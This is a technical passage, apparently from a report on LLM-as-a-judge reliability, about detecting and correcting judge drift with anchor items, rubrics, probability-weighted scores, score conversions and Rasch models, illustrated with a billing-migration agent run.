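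The 60 out of 60 result is limited evidence that the rule works. Li calls the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash a version bump, but the paper's appendix describes the replacement as a smaller model. The new judge was also more lenient, so there was little risk of blaming the product. These streams therefore test whether the anchors detect a change, not whether the rule attributes a fall in scores correctly. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of 498 items. A similar change at step 1,001 of the billing run might go unnoticed until about step 1,500.

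The stricter prompt is the better test of attribution because it lowered scores and could trigger both alarms. In half of those 120 streams, however, the product had also become worse. "Judge" still counted as the correct verdict in that half, although a team that acted only on that verdict would have missed a real problem.

The method also needs frequent anchors. With 50 anchors, sent one every 20 items, it detected the new judge model in only 4 of 60 streams for each type of item. Sending an anchor every five steps would add 400 calls to the billing run's 2,000.

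None of the data came from agent runs. Li also scored each item once per version of the judge and reused the stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. A live judge's noise would slow detection and add some error to the baseline, and the limit on false alarms holds only if the baseline is exact. With noise of 0.5 points on a ten-point scale, the baseline's standard error would be only 0.04 points with 200 anchors, but 0.11 with 20.

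### How many anchors a team needs

Sunkavalli used a simpler test on the essay judges. Both versions of a judge score the same anchors, and a paired t-test checks whether the average difference between their scores could be due to chance. With 20 anchors, the test detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points out of 1,000, required about 100 anchors, and with that many the test detected it 99% of the time. When the judge had not changed, the test reported a change 4% to 6% of the time. Each score was the average of three calls, so 20 anchors take 60 calls per version.

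For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detection, the approximate number of anchors is

m = 7.8 × (SD/shift)²

SD is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' scores for the same anchor. In Sunkavalli's data, it ranged from 47 to 104 points, or about 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale. If SD is 0.75 on the ten-point scale, detecting a half-point shift takes about 18 anchors, and detecting a quarter-point shift takes about 70. A team should therefore identify the smallest shift that would affect its decisions before choosing the number of anchors.

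Sunkavalli also tried monitoring agreement with human scores. With 20 anchors, this detected the largest shift only 77% of the time, and a change in agreement doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient.

Li's method needs more anchors partly because it compares each score with a human label instead of the old version's score. In the essay data, judges' scores varied around the human scores by 153 to 180 points after a correction for average severity, compared with 47 to 104 points between versions. By the formula, comparing with human labels would take roughly 2 to 15 times as many anchors.

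Detecting a change doesn't require the human labels. They cancel when Li's method subtracts the baseline from the average gap, leaving half the average difference between the new and old scores. This helps with agent runs, where people disagree about many steps. In *AgentProcessBench*, two annotators disagreed on 11% of step labels. Human labels are still needed to determine which version is more accurate and to correct its scores.

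The t-test suits a single check, such as after a provider announces an update. If the team ran it every day for three weeks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 66%, assuming independent tests. The team could divide the 5% by the 21 planned tests, or use Li's statistic, which allows unlimited checks.

### Changes that the anchors miss

Li argues that only a change in the judge can change the anchor scores. This seems sound if each anchor goes to the judge in a fresh call. But the verdict "system" also requires that any change in how the judge scores the run show up in the anchor scores, and in an agent run this can fail in several ways.

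One problem is carry-over. If the live judge rates the whole run in one conversation, its earlier ratings may pull the later ones down. Anchors rated in fresh calls wouldn't be affected, so the drop would be wrongly attributed to the agent. Putting the anchors into the same conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the judge would then score them after reading the agent's steps. A change in the agent could shift the anchors' scores, and the anchors could influence the ratings of later steps. Rating both the run and the anchors in fresh calls avoids this.

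Another is a shift that affects only some kinds of steps. Li acknowledges that the anchor statistic, which combines all topics, is less sensitive to a change in just one. Suppose an update makes the billing judge 1 point stricter with cleanup steps and changes nothing else. If cleanup makes up 60% of the late steps, their average score falls by 0.6 points. If it makes up 10% of the anchors, the anchor average falls by only 0.1 points. The paired test would need about 500 anchors to detect this reliably, assuming an SD of 0.75 within each kind of step. If none of the anchors are cleanup steps, the test can't detect the change, however many anchors it uses. Similarly, a test using anchors with short histories could miss a change in how the judge handles very long prompts.

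The judge's errors can also change while its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* tested judges on online-shopping conversations and changed the mix of human scores partway through. The typical error of a Gemma 4 judge with a rubric tuned on the earlier conversations rose from 0.34 to 1.04 points on a scale from 1 to 5. When the same model had examples in its prompt instead of a tuned rubric, its error barely changed (0.56 before and 0.53 after). Anchors from before the change would have shown nothing unusual in either case.

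The standard can change too. If the company tells the billing agent at step 900 to also update the logging system, cleanup that deserved a 4 may now deserve an 8. The old labels would be wrong for the new goal, which is why Li recommends relabeling anchors from time to time.

To cover the run's own kinds of steps, the team could save the judge's full prompts, including the histories, during the run and use some of them as additional anchors. At step 1,200, for example, the current judge could rescore the saved prompts for steps 300, 700 and 1,100. This requires no human labels because the team compares the new scores with the original ones. Neither Li nor Sunkavalli tested this method, and it can't detect a change in the judge that came before a step's first rating. If the judge changes at step 1,001 and the agent begins its cleanup at step 1,100, only the new version has scored the cleanup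 steps, so rescoring them can't show how the old version would have scored them.

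## Stabilizing scores with reference examples, anchor items and recalibration

The word "anchor" has three meanings in this field. Designers of rating scales use it for scale descriptions, which state in words what a score means. Yeadon and colleagues use it for reference examples, which are pieces of already scored work included in the judge's prompt. Sunkavalli uses it for anchor items, which have trusted labels and are scored by the judge in separate calls. Scale descriptions and reference examples change how the judge rates a step. Anchor items don't, but a team can use them to detect a changed judge and to correct scores afterwards.

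### A rubric for the billing run

A short adherence rubric for the billing agent might read:

> Goal: move the billing code to the new payment library and change nothing else.
>
> Score how well the step serves the goal, from 0 to 10. If a step falls between two descriptions, use a score in between.
>
> 10: The step prepares, carries out or tests part of the migration.
>
> 8: The step changes something outside the billing code, and the record shows that the migration needs the change or that the company approved it.
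>
> 3: The step changes something outside the billing code, and the record shows neither.
>
> 0: The step undoes migration work or breaks an instruction.
>
> Example 1: The new library's installer reports a missing server setting, and the agent adds it. Score: 8.
>
> Example 2: The agent renames variables in an email template to make them consistent. Score: 3.

In an earlier example, the judge gave the logging edit at step 1,200 a 7 in most calls but a 4 in 30% of them, depending on whether it considered the edit necessary. It had to decide both whether the edit was justified and how many points that was worth. The rubric sets the points, so the judge only has to search the record for a justification. The company approved the logging change at step 40. If the prompt includes that approval, the edit fits the description of an 8 and resembles Example 1. If the script has cut step 40 from the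 history and nothing else shows a need for the edit, it fits the description of a 3. The judge may then return the same wrong score on every call.

A rubric like this can also increase noise, because it widens the gap between the scores for the two readings from 3 points to 5. If the less common reading occurs in a share p of the calls, the standard deviation is 5 × √(p × (1 − p)). When p is 30%, this is 2.3 points, compared with 1.4 under the old prompt. The new rubric reduces the noise on this step only if p falls below about 8%. A team can check whether noise falls by rating a few dozen debatable steps five times under each rubric.

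### Do descriptions and examples reduce noise?

Most studies of rubrics compare judges' ratings with people's, and few test whether a judge gives the same rating again. In the direct tests described earlier, Haldar and Hockenmaier found that scored examples did not make repeated ratings more consistent, and Yeadon and colleagues found that marking guidance made little difference in their essay experiment.

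Judges have given very consistent verdicts on narrow criteria. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses rubric items that each cover one point and make sense on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers to questions about codebases five times and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of 510 items. *SWE Atlas* did not compare this with a vaguer rubric, so the consistency may come from the questions or the model. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* found the steadiest scores on concrete measures such as efficiency, and the judge's written reasons for its efficiency scores also varied little between repeats.

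Using a scale with fewer points may also help. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which evaluates research agents, replacing three-level grades with yes/no grades raised agreement with humans from about 0.55 to 0.73 macro F1, where 1 is perfect. Much of that gain could come from having fewer options, since random guessing among equally common labels scores 0.33 with three labels and 0.5 with two. In a drift curve, yes/no grades would also hide a decline from fully to partly serving the goal.

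*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without using human labels made five judges agree more with one another but no more with people. A precise rubric can lead every judge to the same reading, even if human raters would choose a different one.

New wording can also change a judge's severity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 10 reasoning models and found that detailed prompts lowered leniency on a yes/no task by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rarely changed. When Sunkavalli had judges rescore essays with a paraphrased rubric, the judges' order from strictest to most lenient stayed much the same in Portuguese (Kendall correlation 0.89) but less so in English (0.56). Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026)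 found for text tasks.

To separate the effect of a new rubric from noise, a team needs to rerun the old one as well. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), an unchanged rerun on Arena-Hard altered 21.2% of individual outcomes. Using criteria that prioritized accuracy raised that share by another 6.7 percentage points, although the overall score hardly moved. Improving the rubric halfway through the billing run would therefore amount to changing the judge, and the team would have to rate the earlier steps again.

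### Correct and false references

A judge can also compare work with a reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on their structured physics questions, measuring error as a share of the available marks. DeepSeek-V3.2's average error was 0.19 without a solution, 0.11 with the correct one and 0.37 with a false one, which contained a deliberate mistake such as a wrong sign or a factor of ten. The other four models followed the same pattern, with errors between 0.22 and 0.38 for false solutions. False solutions affected the models' rankings less. The rank correlation between the five models' average marks and the human marks was 0.85 without a solution, 0.89 with the correct one and 0.77 with the false one.

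Even a correct solution can make a judge too rigid. When five models had the solution, the number of wrong answers that all five gave full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Some of these correct answers differed from the solution only in rounding or phrasing.

For the billing judge, a migration plan would be the equivalent of a model solution. The plan would help the judge recognize necessary steps, but an agent that took another sensible route might lose points. If the company changes the goal during the run and nobody updates the plan, the judge may also mark down steps that the company requested, which would make the drift curve fall.

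Yeadon and colleagues added five physics essay scripts with their human scores to the prompt, chosen to run from nearly the worst to nearly the best. This reduced the average error of the five models' combined marks from 12.9 to 3.2 out of 100, but their rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03. The standard deviation of the models' marks across essays also fell from 9.8 to 4.3, below the 6.1 of the human marks, but this does not show that repeated marks of the same essay became more consistent.

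A judge that ignored the essays and always gave the human average could have done better, with an error of about 2.3. This estimate is based on the wide spread of the human markers' scores and the low agreement between markers, and it assumes the marks were roughly normally distributed. The examples may have taught the models only where marks usually fall. An adherence judge with the same problem would look accurate on a mostly faithful run but miss the steps where the agent strayed.

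### The choice and order of examples

*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) changed the balance of accepted and rejected examples in a judge's four-example prompt. The judge, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether answers to questions about videos were correct. It judged the same answers with each prompt.

| Examples in the prompt | Accepted answers, NExT-QA | Accepted answers, MSVD-QA |
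|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two sets) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

The judge became far too lenient when most of its examples were accepted answers, but it did not become too strict when most were rejected ones. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting answers, so the rejected examples only offset that tendency. They tested only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the mostly accepted set also had a different mix of question types. In a separate test with one example per prompt, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on the example. Some of that variation may come from the model that wrote the answers, because it also saw the examples.

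The order of the examples can matter as well. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering examples changed a model's accuracy by up to 30 points, though that work concerned classification by older models. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that six judges favored certain positions in the list of possible scores, regardless of which scores were there. Its remedy is to repeat the rating with the list in different orders, so that each score appears equally often in each position. According to Ahmad and colleagues, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the score labels, such as the numerals 1 to 5, can also shift ratings.

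The billing rubric has one high-scoring and one low-scoring example, which guards against the imbalance that Ahmad and colleagues found. If the examples and their order stay the same throughout the run, any uniform bias they cause is part of the judge's severity and cancels when the team compares early steps with late ones. The bias may not be uniform, though. Two examples from the installation phase might help the judge rate installation steps but do little for later cleanup steps.

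### Averages and probability-weighted scores

Averaging repeated ratings is the simplest way to reduce noise, and the number of calls needed depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, variation between repeats made up about 23% of the variance in GPT-4.1-mini's scores and 42% in GPT-4o-mini's. Reaching a dependability of 0.80 would take two calls per item with GPT-4.1-mini and three with GPT-4o-mini.

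A team could save calls by repeating only some ratings, but repeating only the low ones would make the whole curve too high. Some scores are low by chance, and repeating those ratings would raise them on average, while scores that were high by chance would stay as they are. Choosing steps by the type of work avoids this.

A judge's score probabilities can provide much of the same information in one call. If the judge answers immediately, the script can record the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one score. For the logging edit, with probabilities of 15% for a 5, 55% for a 6 and 30% for a 7, this gives the 6.15 calculated earlier, which the average of many repeated calls would approach. Rounding errors in the model's calculations can change a single score from a 6 to a 7 but would hardly change the weighted average. The weighted average also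 preserves differences between steps that temperature zero hides. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) found that sampled scores matched human preferences better than deterministic ones, and the loss of those differences may be one reason.

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combines the weighted average with a finer scale. If the original scale has 5 points, the judge uses one with 100 instead. The script takes the probability the model gives each possible score, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, calculates the weighted average and converts it back to the original scale. It rescales them because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't scores.

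Anyone who implements the method should check this step, because the printed formula and the accompanying text differ. The formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities, but in the text it is applied to logits, the model's raw scores for each token. Applying it to logits gives the ordinary weighted average. If it is applied to probabilities, even scores with zero probability get some weight, and on a scale from 0 to 10 the example above would come out at 5.1 instead of 6.15.

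Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's scores conflicted with its own direct comparisons, for example when the answer with the lower score won. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, their scoring method reduced the share of conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9%. Some of that improvement may not come from better scores, because equal scores also counted as a conflict if one answer won the comparison, and breaking such ties at random would resolve about half of them. A separate method for direct comparisons reduced contradictions such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A from 15.2% to 4.4%. Neither result measures how much a judge's ratings vary when they are repeated.

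Probability weighting works less well if the judge reasons before it gives a score, because the reasoning largely determines the score. Averaging over several calls captures variation in the reasoning that the probabilities from one call miss. Yamauchi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning added little when the criteria were clear, so a team with a good rubric might be able to leave out the reasoning. Probability weighting also requires a judge that returns its probabilities, which many hosted models don't.

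### Converting scores with anchor items

Neither averaging nor probability weighting corrects a judge that is too strict. For that, a team can have people label some anchor items and compare the labels with the judge's scores. Suppose a panel and the billing judge rate four steps:

| Anchor item | Panel | Judge | After offset | After linear conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformats a file that it had to open | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
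| Reads documentation in needless detail | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Adapts the log format to the new library | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Replaces a payment function | 9 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

The panel's average is 7 and the judge's is 5, so the offset correction adds 2 points to every score. Linear conversion also corrects the spread. The panel's labels have a standard deviation of 2.12 and the judge's scores one of 1.41, a ratio of 1.5:

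new score = 7 + 1.5 × (old score − 5)

Either method reduces the root-mean-square error from 2.3 points to 1.2. Neither can fix the scores of the second and third items, because the judge gave both a 5 and any formula based only on that score will give them the same result. In this example, linear conversion also multiplies the judge's noise by 1.5, along with the real differences. A real audit needs far more than four items.

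Sunkavalli tested these methods on Portuguese essays that were not used to set the corrections. Averaged over the judges, the typical error was 191 points out of 1,000 without a correction. An offset reduced it to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Linear conversion with 100 essays reduced it to 154, but the difference from the offset was too small to be reliable. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of scores, did worse (178) because it fitted chance features of the anchor essays.

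The drop from 191 to 160 removes about 30% of the squared error. Most of the rest comes from judges disagreeing with the human scores about particular essays, though some of it is error in the human scores. With Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, 56% of all essays fell below the pass mark despite passing human scores. The offset cut this to 10%, but 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so the judge and the human scores still disagreed on about a quarter of the essays. Sunkavalli ran these tests after the planned study and describes them as exploratory.

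Offsets work much better for comparing averages before and after a judge update. Switching the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would have made an unchanged group of essays appear 133 points worse. Correcting each version with 100 anchor essays reduced this false decline to an average of 0.1 points, and the remaining error was within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases.

In the billing run, the same method could correct for an update at step 1,001 that makes the judge 1.33 points stricter. Both versions would score the same anchor items, and the team would add the average difference to all later scores. This requires no human labels, because the aim is only to put both halves of the curve on one scale. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.75 points per item, 20 items estimate the shift with a standard error of 0.17. A change halfway through the run affects the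 fitted line by 1.5 times its size, so the offset alone gives the corrected line an error of about 0.25 points, six times the 0.04 from judge noise. With 100 anchor items the error is still 0.11, and rating the run more times would not reduce it.

A single offset also assumes that the judge is equally strict with good and bad work. Sunkavalli checked this on four sets of English essays with two human ratings each. The judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones in two sets, showed no such pattern in the third, and were harsher on weak essays in the fourth. If an adherence judge marked down good steps more than bad ones, a real decline in the agent's behavior would look smaller than it was, and an offset would not correct this.

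### When a conversion is not enough

Zhang and Yang tested how well one formula could convert an old judge's scores into a new judge's. For the Qwen update, a linear formula based on at least 40 research proposals typically accounted for 76% to 81% of the change in the average score. In 77% of the Gemma trials with 80 proposals, it accounted for less than two-thirds of the change.

The results for individual proposals were much worse. The new judge was harsher than the old one on some proposals and more lenient on others, and a linear formula fitted to 220 proposals accounted for less than 8% of this variation in either model pair. Some of the variation was unpredictable noise. But for Gemma, observable features of the proposals predicted 46% of the variation where the gap between versions was reliable, which means that much of that variation was systematic. A conversion can therefore correct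 the average level of a drift curve and still give the wrong score for a particular step.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to decide what to do before a new version takes over. For example, 48 anchor items, scored twice by each version, take 192 calls. The items should include clearly good and clearly bad ones. The team then checks for three problems in this order:

| Problem | Warning sign | Action |
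|---|---|---|
| The new judge no longer distinguishes items | More than half of the items get the same score, or the gap between good and bad items is below 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| The order of the items has changed | The rank correlation between the versions is lower than between two runs of either version | Score everything again with the new version, or keep the old one |
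| Only the general level has changed | More than 10% of the items fall on different sides of the decision threshold | Convert the scores with anchor items |

The order prevents wasted work, because a conversion can repair only the third problem.

The thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang wrote down after seeing part of their data. They then applied the rule to the hosted GPT and DeepSeek models. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put 12.5% of 48 items on different sides of the threshold, so the rule recommended conversion. On a larger set, the disagreement was 33%, and conversion reduced it to 19%. The rule also recommended conversion for the DeepSeek pair, so neither test shows whether the rule can detect a changed order in new data.

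The test for a changed order may also be too sensitive. The two Qwen versions agreed slightly less on the ranking of proposals than repeated runs of either version did, so under this test the team should score everything again. Yet Zhang and Yang treat the update mainly as a shift in level and show that converting the scores helped.

An audit of the billing judge would need anchor items with widely differing labels. More than half of the steps in a faithful run may deserve the same score, so a random sample could make a reliable judge look unreliable. Rescoring the whole run takes 2,000 calls, about ten times as many as the audit. For a finished run of this length, it may still be easier to rescore every step with one version of the judge than to convert scores between versions.

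### Rasch models of severity

Rasch models estimate the quality of the items and the severity of the raters together. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) applied the many-facet model described earlier to hate-speech ratings by nine language models. In this model, raising a rater's severity by 0.5 multiplies the odds of choosing the higher of two neighboring answers by 0.61. This lowers a 50% chance to 38%, but a 95% chance only to 92%. Severity therefore matters less near the ends of the scale, where a fixed offset would be too large.

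Sachdeva and Boudol first used human ratings to estimate how hateful each comment was and how hard it was to score highly on each question. They kept those values fixed to place nine language models on the human scale. All nine flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. When they let each model's severity differ between the ten questions, 30 of the 90 corrections were statistically significant, so a single severity per model was not enough. The models were generally readier than expected to call a comment hate speech, but more reluctant to say that it dehumanized people or called for violence. The equivalent for an adherence judge would be rating migration steps more or less severely than cleanup steps.

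The model's thresholds between neighboring answers show whether a judge uses the scale sensibly. They should rise from one answer to the next, but they were out of order for the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide. The nine judges still agreed well on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so measuring their agreement would not have revealed the problem. If an adherence judge's threshold for a 6 were lower than its threshold for a 5, a 5 would not be the most likely score at any level of adherence, and the team could merge it with a neighboring score.

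A Rasch model needs overlapping ratings. If the old judge rated only the first 1,000 steps and the new one only the rest, the Rasch model could not separate a stricter judge from a worse agent. Anchor items scored by both versions provide that overlap. To estimate whether a judge is too strict with cleanup, the team also needs human labels for cleanup steps and other steps, because low scores might mean that the cleanup steps are worse. Sachdeva and Boudol collected only one rating per comment from each language model, so their results don't separate a model's noise from its lasting tendencies.

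### What each method corrects and costs

The costs below are for the 2,000-step billing run, starting from one fresh call per step. None of the methods in the table removes carry-over, but the fresh calls prevent it.

| Method | What it can correct | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale descriptions | Different readings of the same score | Errors from missing history; the effect on noise is uncertain | Writing and testing; slightly longer prompts |
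| Reference examples | Severity and use of the scale | Poor ranking; bias from the choice of examples | A few human scores; longer prompts |
| Averaging three calls | About 42% of the standard deviation of judge noise | Severity and repeated mistakes | 4,000 extra calls |
| Probability-weighted scores | Noise in choosing the final score | Differences in reasoning between calls; severity | No extra calls, but the judge must reveal its probabilities |
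| Offset from anchor items | Constant severity or a uniform shift between versions | Disagreement about particular steps | 600 calls for 100 items, scored three times by two versions; human labels to match a human scale |
| Linear conversion | Severity and a compressed scale | Disagreement about particular steps; noise may grow | The same as for an offset |
| 200-call audit | Nothing directly; it guides the choice of remedy | All errors, until the team acts | About 200 calls and some labeled items |
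| Scoring the run again with one version | Any difference between versions | That version's own severity and mistakes | 2,000 calls |
| Rasch model | Severity, including differences between kinds of step | Mistakes about single steps | Overlapping ratings, human labels and statistical work |

If the judge is updated halfway through the run, averaging is a poor use of calls because the false drop of 1.33 points would remain. Estimating an offset from 100 anchor items would take 600 calls. If the update affects all kinds of steps equally, the estimate would be off by less than 0.1 points.
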